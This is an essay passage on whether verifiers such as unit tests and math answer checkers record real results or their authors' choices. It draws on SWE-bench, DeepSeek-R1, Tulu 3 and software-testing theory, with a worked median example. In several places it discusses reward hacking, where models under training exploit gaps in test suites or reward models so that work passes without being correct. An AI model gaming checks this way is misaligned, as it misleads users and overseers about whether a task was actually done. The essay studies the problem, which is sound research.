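# Do unit tests and answer checkers measure results or record their authors' judgments?

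## What happens when a verifier passes or fails an answer

In machine learning, a verifier is a program that returns pass or fail on a piece of work, without a person or learned model deciding at that moment. Two kinds are common. A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares what happens with what the test's author expected. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a written response, usually to a mathematics problem, and compares it with a stored answer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use verifiers to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) and to supply the reward in training.

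Both kinds of verifier need a reference, which is the stored answer, solution or test suite they compare the work against. The test author is whoever chose the reference, the inputs and the tolerances, even if the whole test is one number in an answer key. The specification is what the work has to do, whether that is written down in full, written down in part or only assumed. The reference can contain more or less than the specification.

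### Grading a code change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has been the most widely used benchmark of this kind for programming, turned records of ordinary software maintenance into 2,294 graded tasks. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, users report bugs or request features in "issues", and contributors respond with "pull requests", proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or refuse. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. A contributor who fixes a bug often writes tests for the fix, and SWE-bench uses those tests as the verifier for other solutions to the same issue.

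The team then ran each task's tests twice, before and after applying the human fix, and recorded which ones passed. Tests that went from fail to pass check whether a solution resolves the issue. Tests that passed both times are regression tests, which check that a solution doesn't break something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. The team threw out candidates without a fail-to-pass test. It also excluded tasks whose tests call functions or classes introduced by the human fix, since their names are usually arbitrary and a solver can't guess them.

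A model under evaluation receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests. It produces a patch, a file that lists lines to add and remove, and the grading program then works through these steps:

1. It resets the project to its state before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the test files from the original pull request.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the program tries to repair its formatting, and a patch that still does not apply scores 0.
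4. It runs the tests and reads from the log which ones passed. A test missing from the log counts as a failure.
5. It marks the task as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test has passed.

There is no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a patch that fixes half of a bug scores the same as no valid patch.

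The procedure works well for a task shown in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. The issue describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Calling the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` crashes with an error about an unassigned variable. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on the text from the issue and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1), which probably nobody would dispute. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has since stopped reporting scores on the subset, partly because its auditors found that the tests for some other tasks reject correct fixes.

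### Checking a mathematical answer

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a text, normalizes it, and compares it with the key, without running the work. These steps are simple when the answers are simple. The grade-school word problems in GSM8K all have integer answers, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues could score final answers by exact string matching (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022).

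MATH, a set of competition problems, is harder to check because its answers include expressions such as 2√3 or (−∞, 2], and a model can write the same value in many ways. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a complete procedure. The checker looks for the last boxed expression, since models usually put their final answer in a box. If there is none, it looks for the words "the final answer is". It does not fall back on the last number in the response, because a number from the middle of the reasoning could match the key by accident. It then strips units, currency signs and the like, and rewrites fractions and roots in a standard form. It does this under two separate conventions and accepts a match under either. If neither matches and both answers parse as real numbers, it compares them with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. If there is still no match, it uses algebra software to simplify the difference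 between the two expressions and accepts the answer if the result is zero. Each of these symbolic checks has a five-second limit, because some model answers can take very long to simplify.

Other builders choose different rules. The checker in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tries several spellings of each answer, accepts if any pair matches, and treats a response with no extractable answer as a non-match. Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examines four checkers, one of which accepts numbers that differ by up to one part in ten thousand. Xin observes that every step in such checkers is a design decision with a failure mode. These choices affect reported results. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, reports that looking for the answer in three formats instead of one could raise a score on MATH by up to 10 points, even though the model's mathematics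 had not improved.

### From grade to reward

The checkers that turn responses into benchmark scores also supply rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a number for each, and shifts toward the kind that scored well. In RLVR that number comes from a verifier, whereas in earlier practice it came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, writes the reward as r = V(x, y, y*), where x is the prompt, y the response, y* the reference, V the verifier, and r either 0 or 1. (*Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.) In a common version of RLVR, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program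 subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass becomes about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that this procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including responses it accepts by mistake.

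### A worked example

Suppose the task is "return the median of a list", and the test author writes two tests, one checking that [1, 2, 3] gives 2 and the other that [5] gives 5. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) represents such a suite as a set of input-output pairs (I₁, O₁), …, (Iₘ, Oₘ) that defines a binary reward. A program f earns the reward if f(Iⱼ) = Oⱼ for every j.

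A program that returns the middle element of the list without sorting it first passes the suite because it returns the expected values, 2 and 5. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns 1, which is not the median under any convention, but the suite contains no unsorted list.

The author may notice that the suite is thin and add a third test, [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2.5. This rests on a convention. A list of even length has two middle values, and one common practice is to average them, while another is to take the lower (Python's standard library offers both, as `median` and `median_low`). A program that sorts the list and returns the lower median gives 2 and fails, although the task never said which convention to use. Here is how four programs fare:

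| Program | [1, 2, 3] → 2 | [5] → 5 | [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2.5 | Verdict on three tests | On [3, 1, 2], which the suite omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle element, no sorting | 2 | 5 | 3 | fail | 1 (wrong) |
| Sorts, takes the lower median | 2 | 5 | 2 | fail | 2 (right) |
| Averages the middle two, no sorting | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | pass | 1 (wrong) |
| Sorts, averages the middle two | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | pass | 2 (right) |

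The first program fails the extra test, but for a reason unrelated to sorting. The third program in the table, which is slightly different but has the same defect, passes. The second program fails, although many people would accept it as a correct answer to the task as worded.

To call either verdict a mistake, we need some idea of the intended outcome, meaning what the person who set the task wanted. A false positive is a pass for work that does not achieve that outcome, and a false negative is a fail for work that does. The third program's pass is a false positive on any sensible reading of the task. The second program's fail is harder to classify, and the verifier's output can't settle the question. If the person who set the task would have been happy with either convention, the fail is a false negative. If they needed the average, perhaps because other code depends on it, the fail is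 correct and the wording of the task is at fault.

Gupta and Joshi face the same difficulty in mathematics. They define errors against the reward the designer intends, usually for a correct final answer, and remark that this "is already a choice", because a designer who wanted valid reasoning would have to count a right answer reached by flawed steps as a false positive.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization* claims that checks of this sort reliably expose some bad solutions but cannot reliably certify good ones. The unsorted programs support the second part. The example also shows that the first part holds only where the expected outputs follow from the specification. If the test's author has added a convention, a fail may show only that the programmer chose a different one.

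### The parts of a verdict

A verdict on the median program combines an event, a standard and a conclusion, which are worth separating. The event is that the program returned 2 when given [1, 2, 3], which anyone can check by running it again. The standard is that 2 was the expected output, which the test author wrote down beforehand. The conclusion is that the task is done.

The comparison between event and standard is mechanical, but the conclusion comes from a rule that the builders of the benchmark or the training run adopted, and they sometimes state that rule. Jimenez and colleagues write that when the patch applies and all the tests pass, "we consider the proposed solution to have successfully resolved the issue." OpenAI is more categorical in its announcement of the screened subset, writing that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue." The difference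 in wording hardly matters for `kernS`, since the test repeats the call that crashed, but it decides whether the description of the median program that never sorts is true.

In mathematics, a verifier detects only that the response contains a certain string, such as "0.5". The standard is the answer key, say 1/2, together with the rules for deciding whether the two are the same number. People usually conclude from a pass that the model solved the problem, which is a much stronger claim than that it wrote "0.5".

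Errors can occur in the event, the standard or the conclusion. OpenAI began its 2024 screening partly because of a fault in the event, since tests can fail whatever the patch contains when the software environment is set up badly. With the added median test, nobody disputes the event, but the standard goes beyond the task. In the original two-test suite, the event and the standard are both sound, but the conclusion is not, because two short sorted lists are too little evidence that a program computes medians.

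### Three senses of "outcome"

People often describe verifiers as scoring outcomes, and the word has at least three meanings here.

In machine learning, "outcome" usually means the final product as opposed to the steps that led to it. Uesato and colleagues compared "outcome-based" training, which supervises only the final result, with "process-based" training, which supervises each step of the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) drew the same distinction, and researchers still use it: *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) places ordinary RLVR at the outcome level and proposes program checks for the individual steps. In this sense, "outcome" specifies which part of a response the grader looks at, but not how the grader judges it. A teacher who marked only the last line of each solution, even arbitrarily, would still be giving outcome supervision.

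An outcome can also be what we observe when we run the work. For example, the median program returned 2, and the call to `kernS` no longer crashed. Code has many outcomes of this kind, but a written answer to a mathematics problem has almost none because the checker only reads it.

The third sense is the state of affairs that somebody wanted, such as the bug being gone for the people who hit it, or the person who asked for a median function having one that works on their lists. This is what consequentialists evaluate, because they judge the ethics of an action by how good its consequences are. A log line that reads "passed" matters to them only to the extent that it accompanies such a state of affairs.

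*Tulu 3* presents RLVR as a method for tasks "with verifiable outcomes", but "outcome" has several senses, and a claim that is true in one can easily be mistaken for a claim in another. If it means the final product, the reward depends on the outcome by construction. If it means an observed event, the reward depends on it when the verifier runs code. If it means the state of affairs that somebody wanted, it is an open question whether the reward depends on it. The question here is how far a pass establishes that the intended outcome has come about, and how far it establishes only that an event met a standard which a test author had already fixed.

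There are three main views of what a pass means. On the outcome view, a pass is a real result that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the work. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* when they write that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact." On the encoded-judgment view, a pass records agreement with choices the test author made before seeing the work, so the third median test reflects its author's preference for averaging as much as any fact about the program. On the measurement view, a verifier is an instrument that measures a real outcome with some false positives and false negatives. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) treat it this way in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* when they argue that the feedback available during training is generally not enough to reveal which accepted responses are wrong.

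## The case that a pass is a real result

The outcome view draws on a broader argument about where an AI system's rewards should come from, made in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Sutton won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and Silver led research on it at Google DeepMind. Their essay is about AI agents in general, not test suites, but it makes the distinction that defenders of the outcome view need.

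Silver and Sutton observe that developers usually train language models on "human prejudgement". An expert judges something the model proposes, such as a piece of health advice, or picks the best of several proposals. The expert does this before anyone has followed the advice, so the reward reflects what the expert expects to happen. Silver and Sutton think this limits what the model can achieve, because it can't discover a strategy that the expert would underrate.

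They propose grounded rewards instead, meaning "signals that arise from the environment itself." A health assistant's reward could come from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's could come from exam results, and a system that designs materials could learn from measurements of tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too. A report from someone who ate a cake and found it tasty counts because it describes a consequence of following the recipe, while an expert's opinion of the recipe before anyone has baked it does not.

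Some mathematics and programming already count as experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a language software can check, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also mention coding systems that run their code and observe what happens. A unit test also runs code, so a pass looks like a grounded reward.

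### Why developers prefer rules to learned rewards

The developers who made verifiers popular in training had more practical reasons. The usual alternative was a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Reward models make mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. The model in training learns to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

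*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero whose entire reward came from fixed rules. DeepSeek used an answer checker for mathematics and predefined test cases for programming contests, and its researchers say the test cases give "objective feedback on correctness." A second, equally weighted reward was for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The researchers avoided reward models for the mathematics and programming tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes computing power and complicates the system.

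On AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Loose matching or lucky guesses can't plausibly explain a gain of that size, since a random guess is right about one time in a thousand. The rules evidently pushed the model toward right answers. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it also used reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

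In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested the choice more directly by comparing training on the verifier's reward alone with training on that reward plus a reward model's score. On GSM8K, the grade-school problem set, the verifier alone did better, and the added scores seemed to introduce noise. The GSM8K test uses the same sort of answer matching as the training reward, which favors the verifier somewhat, but the averages over other benchmarks were also noisier with the added scores.

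The team also found that a verifier doesn't prevent overoptimization, in which a model improves on its reward at the expense of other abilities. When they let the model drift further from its starting point, its average score usually fell. Some runs of their smallest model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, above the 87.6% of the version they released, but these models tended to do worse on other tests.

The evidence so far shows only that verifiers are harder to exploit than reward models. Other writers claim that verifiers can't be exploited at all. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the reward in RLVR as "indisputable" and write that it effectively eliminates reward hacking: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." Gupta and Joshi report that at least one team has called exact matching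 unhackable. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes combining verifiers with rewards for individual reasoning steps, makes a more careful claim, that outcome rewards are reliable and difficult to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy." The dispute is over whether verifiers meet that condition.

The remark about compilers is true, but compilers don't usually determine the reward for a programming task. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, however persuasive the model's output is. It would accept the median function that never sorts its list, because that function is well-formed. The reward usually comes from a test suite, and Srivastava and Aggarwal recognize this later in the same section, where they warn that a model will exploit the gaps in a suite that isn't exhaustive.

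A defender of the outcome view therefore has to explain why a verifier that nobody can sway should also be right. Four arguments support different parts of the verdict.

### What code does when it runs

When a test calls a function, the computer runs the code and returns a value that doesn't depend on what the test author or the programmer hoped to see. Anyone who doubts the value can run the call again. This gives testing an advantage over reading the code. A reviewer who finds a median function convincing has formed an opinion about it, but someone who runs it on [3, 1, 2] and gets 1 instead of 2 has found an error, however confident the reviewer was.

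This argument establishes that a pass records what the program did, but not whether the expected value was right or whether the author ran the program on inputs that matter.

The fact that a pass is a physical event is weaker evidence of objectivity than it seems, because a reward model also runs on a computer. Its parameters stay fixed while it scores a response, nobody's opinion changes the score at that moment, and anyone with a copy of the model can reproduce it. If being a physical event were enough, the reward models that DeepSeek avoided would be objective too. A unit test differs because it runs the code, on at least one input, in something like the way a user will run it. An answer checker lacks this advantage because it only reads the model's solution.

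### Facts about right answers

The product of 7 and 13 would still be 91 if every answer key listed 92, whereas an essay's grade depends partly on the grader. Mathematics therefore seems to be the best case for the outcome view, and many people who call verifiers objective probably have it in mind.

However, the argument is about what the standard ought to be, and a verifier can only apply the standard it has. If somebody changes the answer key from 91 to 92, a model that answers 91 now fails and a model that answers 92 passes, even though the mathematics is the same. The verdict depends on the mathematics only because whoever wrote the key was careful, and some keys are wrong.

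Still, the argument rules out a crude version of the encoded-judgment view, in which an answer key is merely somebody's preference. An author who wrote 92 made a mistake that anyone can prove by multiplying. The same is true of some unit tests. The median of [1, 2, 3] is 2 by any definition, so an author who expects 2 is reporting a fact. But no calculation can show that the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] has to be 2.5, because that value depends on the convention of averaging the two middle numbers. The appeal to mathematical fact therefore supports only the first expected value, although both look the same in the test file and the log.

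### Verdicts that surprise the author

Programmers often write a test expecting their code to pass, and it fails. This could not happen if the result only repeated the programmer's opinion of the code. Someone who writes tests for other people's code usually hasn't seen that code and has no opinion of it to record. The outcome view is right, at least, that a pass doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the particular program that passed.

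A verifier can also pass an answer reached by a method that its author never imagined. DeepSeek relied on this when training R1-Zero. Its researchers suspected that human-written solutions would confine the model to human patterns of reasoning, so they skipped the usual training on such solutions and rewarded correct final answers without constraining the steps. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to check earlier steps and try alternative approaches, although nobody had specified these behaviors in the reward.

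Silver and Sutton's more famous example is AlphaZero, a program that was rewarded for winning. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. People invented the rules of chess, including what counts as a win, but a win is still a real result. A defender of the outcome view can say the same about a test suite. Its author decides what counts as a pass, and the program's behavior then determines whether it passes.

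I think chess is about as good an analogy as a defender of this view could find, but it differs from testing in an important way. Checkmate is all there is to winning at chess, whereas a test suite stands in for something else that a person wanted, and a program can pass the tests without supplying it. The median function that never sorts passes both of its tests within the rules, but its user will still get wrong medians.

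The surprises are also limited. A program can reach the expected value by an unexpected route, but it can't pass by returning a different value that is equally good. A human grader who had never thought of the lower median could see the answer 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4], recognize a common convention and accept it, but that answer fails a comparison with 2.5. In this respect, a fixed expected value is more restrictive than the expert raters whom Silver and Sutton criticize, because experts can change their minds when they see the work. The freedom to use any method also includes bad ones. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that rewarding only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as a rigorous proof.

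### Checks that need no stored answer

The arguments so far apply to reference checks, which compare the work with something the author stored. Some tasks allow a property check, which tests directly whether the work has the required property. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 91. A reference check would compare the response with the stored pair 7 and 13. A property check would multiply the two numbers in the response and test whether the result is 91.

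Someone can write a property check without knowing the answer. Most people can't factor 8,051 at a glance, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. For the same reason, a property check can accept several right answers without a list of them. If the number is 30, multiplication confirms that 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6 are all correct. A reference check with only 5 × 6 in its key would reject the other two.

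This is the strongest argument for the outcome view because it largely answers the objection that the verdict depends on a key. The author chose the question, but arithmetic settles whether a response answers it. The author does have to state the property correctly, since 1 × 91 would pass without the condition that both numbers exceed 1. With that condition, a pass means that the model has found two such numbers, and it is hard to say what further judgment the pass could record.

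AlphaProof's proving system also works without a stored answer, because it checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules. It doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

A property check also works for an ordinary programming task like finding the median. A number m is a median of a list if at least half of the entries are no larger than m and at least half are no smaller. The author can generate thousands of lists in random order and apply this condition to whatever the program returns, without computing any medians. For [3, 1, 2], the program that doesn't sort returns 1. Only one of the three entries is no larger than 1, so the program fails. For [1, 2, 3, 4], every number from 2 to 3 meets the condition, so the program that returns the lower median, 2, now passes.

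The property check is clearly better than the three stored values, but it still depends on the author's choices. If the user needs the average of the middle two numbers, accepting 2 is a false positive, and the author can prevent it only by adding the averaging convention to the property. The author also chooses the inputs, or a rule for generating them. On the original two sorted lists, the property check would pass the program that doesn't sort, just as the stored values did. Checking a factorization doesn't have this problem, because the task concerns one number and one multiplication covers all of it. A median function has to work on every list, and a test can run it on only some of them.

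A property can also be real and easy to check without being what the person mainly wanted. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts that Lambert and colleagues used for RLVR asked the model to follow explicit constraints, such as a minimum length. They wrote a function to check each type of constraint. A response that passes a length check is long enough, whatever anyone thinks of it, but it may be a useless reply to the rest of the prompt. Lambert and colleagues observed overoptimization on these prompts as well.

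### On which side of the line a unit test falls

On Silver and Sutton's definition of prejudgement, a unit test is closer to a measurement than to an expert's rating. Their expert judges a particular action before its consequences appear. A test author also decides something in advance, usually before the work exists, but the decision is about which consequences would be acceptable. The code still has to run and produce them, so the reward depends on what the code does.

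Their own examples support this reading. They count exam results as grounded, even though an examiner normally writes the questions and the marking scheme before any student takes the exam. If fixing a standard in advance disqualified a reward, it would disqualify exam results too. A test suite is a lot like an exam, because somebody picks a few questions from a much larger subject, decides what the answers should be, and takes the score as evidence about the rest.

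A unit test only partly resembles an exam used to reward a tutoring system. The student sits the exam, so the tutor can normally score well only by changing what the student knows. A unit test examines the model's own product before anyone has used it, so it measures a consequence, but a very early one. A comparable reward for the tutor might be whether its lesson plan loads on the student's computer and displays the right pages.

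A heart rate is different again. Nobody stores the correct heart rate in advance. The user's rate might settle at a value that no expert predicted, and a reward based on it would still reflect the change. The nearest equivalent in programming is a speed test, which yields a number that no one wrote down beforehand. (Silver and Sutton include speed, efficiency and error rates in their long list of grounded signals.)

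| Reward | What it depends on after the agent acts | What somebody chose in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's rating of a fitness plan | The expert's opinion of the plan | Who the expert is |
| Resting heart rate | The user's body | That heart rate matters, and which direction is better |
| Spanish exam result | The student's answers | The questions and the marking scheme |
| Running time of a program | How long the program takes | The inputs and the machine |
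| Unit test with stored values | What the program returns | The inputs and the expected outputs |
| Answer checker | The text of the final answer | The answer key and the matching rules |
| Multiplying proposed factors | The product of the two numbers | The number to factor, and the ban on 1 |

Every row involves some human choice, so human choice alone can't distinguish grounded rewards from the rest. Silver and Sutton don't claim otherwise. They suggest that a user should state a goal, such as "improve my fitness," and the system should select and combine signals to suit it.

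Answer checkers are harder to classify, and Silver and Sutton treat them in two different ways in their essay. They praise DeepSeek's work as a success for self-generated data in mathematics, although the reward in that work came from comparison with known answers. But when they discuss reasoning, they place training a model to match correct answers "as determined by human experts" in the era of human data, and warn that the model may inherit the experts' errors. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. This second treatment fits their definition better, because nothing happens after the model writes its answer that a checker could measure. If the answer key is right, the reward will match the truth, but only because an expert worked out the answer beforehand.

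Even a fully grounded reward can miss what the person wanted. Beta blockers lower a resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, and a heart-rate monitor would accurately record the drop. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people game the goals they are given and that their own approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They propose revising the reward whenever users show that they are unhappy with the results. A fixed test suite doesn't change when users complain, so even if a user keeps reporting the wrong median, the function that never sorts will keep passing until somebody writes another test.

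## The case that a pass is an encoded judgment

The function that never sorts returns 1 for [3, 1, 2], and nothing in the run shows that 1 is wrong. Someone who knows what a median is has to make that judgment. The encoded-judgment view starts from this dependence on a person. It draws mainly on software testing research and a philosophical debate about what makes a program correct, and most of these sources predate today's language models.

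### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior and traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting an oracle. By 2015, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but a machine-generated input comes without an expected output.

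A test's author can work out the median of a short list of numbers by hand. Elaine Weyuker drew attention to much harder cases in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. People write some programs to find answers they don't know. For example, an engineer who needs a program to predict how hot each part of a new engine will get has no known temperatures to compare the prediction with.

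Weyuker also noted that a tester can sometimes reject an output without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, illustrates this with the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A program that returns 4.2 for cos(72) must be wrong. But an output within that range may be wrong too. A program that reads 72 as degrees returns about 0.31, and one that reads it as radians returns about −0.97. Both values are in range, so only someone who knows which unit the user meant can choose between them.

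Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on oracles by where knowledge of the right answer comes from. In the largest group, 317 publications, it comes from a formal specification. In another 245, it comes from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, and in 76 it comes from general knowledge, for example that programs shouldn't crash. The remaining 56 deal with cases where no automated oracle exists and a person has to check the output.

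None of these sources removes the need for a decision. An oracle can be derived by having a second team write the same program independently and comparing outputs. But if one team computes the median by averaging the middle two numbers and the other takes the lower, their programs will disagree about [1, 2, 3, 4], although neither team has made a mistake. Whether a crash is a fault also depends on what the program is for. Barr and colleagues point out that crashing can be acceptable or desired, as in systems designed to find crashes.

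Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, put the matter in notation that shows where the judgment enters. Let P be a set of programs, S a set of specifications, T a set of tests and O a set of oracles. They define three relations:

- corr ⊆ P × S holds when a program is correct with respect to a specification.
- corrₜ ⊆ T × P × S holds when the specification is satisfied for a program on one particular test.
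- Each oracle o in O is a relation o ⊆ T × P, which holds when the program passes the test.

The specification, S, appears in both definitions of correctness but not in the definition of an oracle, which takes a test and a program and returns a verdict. An oracle's verdicts therefore reflect the specification only if somebody built the oracle to match it.

An earlier framework by Gourlay did include the specification, but it allowed only one oracle and required only that this oracle accept every correct program. Staats and colleagues observe that an oracle that accepts everything would meet that requirement. They replaced the single oracle with a set of oracles because the same test can have many. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4], a test author could demand 2.5, demand 2, accept anything from 2 to 3, or check only that the program doesn't crash.

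By "specification" they mean an ideal statement of what the software should do, which may differ from any written document. Barr and colleagues similarly imagine an oracle that always gives the right answer, and remark that nobody can know what it would say except in trivial cases. They also mention a more radical position, on which human oracles are correct by definition and correctness becomes "a subjective human assessment," but only as something one could argue philosophically. The encoded-judgment view requires only the claim that the standard comes from outside the test run.

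### Correct with respect to what

Philosophers of computer science have defended a more general version of that claim, that no program is correct or incorrect on its own. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued this at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. His target was program verification, in which computer scientists prove mathematically that a program satisfies a specification. (The word is the same, but these proofs cover every possible input, whereas a test suite tries a few.)

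Smith imagines a programmer who specifies that a factoring program, given a number C, must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, because 1 × 14 is 14. The programmer then adds to the specification that neither number may be 1, and a new program returns −1 and −14, which also meets it. The factoring check for 91 in the previous section rules out both kinds of answer only because its author thought to require whole numbers greater than 1.

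Smith concludes that such a proof shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". A unit test gives weaker evidence than a proof, so his conclusion applies to it too. Passing shows that the program is consistent with the expected outputs for the inputs the author tried.

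*Program Correctness* (2025), a set of Adobe conference slides, makes the point by giving one function four specifications. The function is supposed to solve the equation ax² + bx + c = 0. Its code stays the same, and only the comment describing what it should return changes. The first comment requires an x for which the equation holds. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no real solution, so the function returns NaN ("not a number") on that input and is incorrect. The second comment allows either a solution or NaN, so the same output is now correct.

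The example also shows that an output's correctness doesn't depend only on the specification. The printed formula is missing brackets, so for x² − 3x + 2 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 2, it gives 3.5. That is wrong under all four comments. An author could excuse it only by giving up the idea that the function solves the equation.

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, explains that a description becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over a program, so that if the two disagree, the program has to change. His example is the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. On its own, the definition is mathematics and isn't about any program. If somebody finds a program on a scrap of paper, runs it a few times and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors, the definition serves as a theory of the program, and it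 is the theory that has to change if the two disagree. The same definition and program could instead be a specification and its implementation, and the difference lies in which one people are prepared to revise.

When a test fails, software developers sometimes fix the code and sometimes decide that the test was wrong and fix that instead. In a benchmark or a training run, the grading program counts every mismatch as an error in the work, so the tests function as a specification whether or not anyone has checked that they are correct.

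The philosopher Saul Kripke made a related point about machines, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. A machine whose wires melt seems to have malfunctioned, but its designer could have wanted them to melt, so whether it has malfunctioned doesn't depend on the physical machine alone. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, replies to Turner that programs need not have purposes. That may be right, but it is of little help to the outcome view, because a program without a purpose can return 2 but can't succeed or fail until somebody wants something from it.

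This leaves the problem of which specification counts. *The Specification of 'Specification'* (Partridge and Galton, 1995) found that computer scientists had no agreed meaning for the term that stood up to scrutiny. Smith describes a chain in which the public wants peace, the president takes that to require a strong defense, the Defense Department takes that to require nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician whose program has to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program might do exactly what the technician intended and still not help bring about the peace the public wanted.

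The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives a more ordinary example. Customers want a phone app that stops annoying calls from call centers. The specification requires the app to block every number on a list and update the list every so many days. If a call center gets a new number, its calls will come through until the next update, but the app will still meet its specification. The customers' intention is the standard for judging the specification, which is the standard for judging the app, but a unit test examines only the app.

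### What the author decides

A test author has to decide at least five things before any work arrives, and all of them come up in the task of writing a median function.

- **Which inputs to try.** The original author chose only lists that were already in order, which is why the function that never sorts passed.
- **What output to expect.** For [1, 2, 3, 4], this means choosing between 2.5 and 2. An empty list has no median, so the author would have to decide whether the function should report an error or return some special value.
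- **How much tolerance to allow.** In Python, averaging 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.15000000000000002, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. A test that demands exactly 0.15 fails a correct function. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although the difference doesn't matter to anyone using the program.
- **Which names and formats to require.** If the test calls `median` and the programmer named the function `find_median`, the test fails before it computes anything. A function that prints the answer instead of returning it fails too. Auditors at OpenAI, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, blame some overly strict tests on the fact that contributors wrote them to validate one specific change.
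- **What to leave unchecked.** A median function may sort the user's own list and leave it in the new order, which is a nasty surprise if the order mattered. A test that looks only at the returned number will pass it. The author also decides, usually by not thinking about it, that a function may take an hour on a list of a million entries.

Authors make many of these decisions without noticing. Somebody who types [1, 2, 3] because it is the easiest list to type hasn't concluded that order is irrelevant, but the suite grades programs as if order were irrelevant. "Judgment" is a slightly generous word for these decisions, because they include habits and oversights as well as considered choices such as the averaging convention.

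### The argument and the thermometer

With these pieces in place, the encoded-judgment view amounts to a short argument:

1. A verifier gives its verdict by comparing the work's behavior, or its text, with a standard.
2. The work does not supply this standard.
3. The test author fixes the standard before seeing the work.
4. So a pass records that the work agreed with the author's choices, and it shows that the intended outcome has come about only to the extent that those choices captured the outcome.

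I think the argument is sound if "choices" includes the oversights. But it doesn't show that a pass is nothing more than the author's opinion, as people who hold the view are tempted to conclude. The author controls only one side of the comparison in the first premise.

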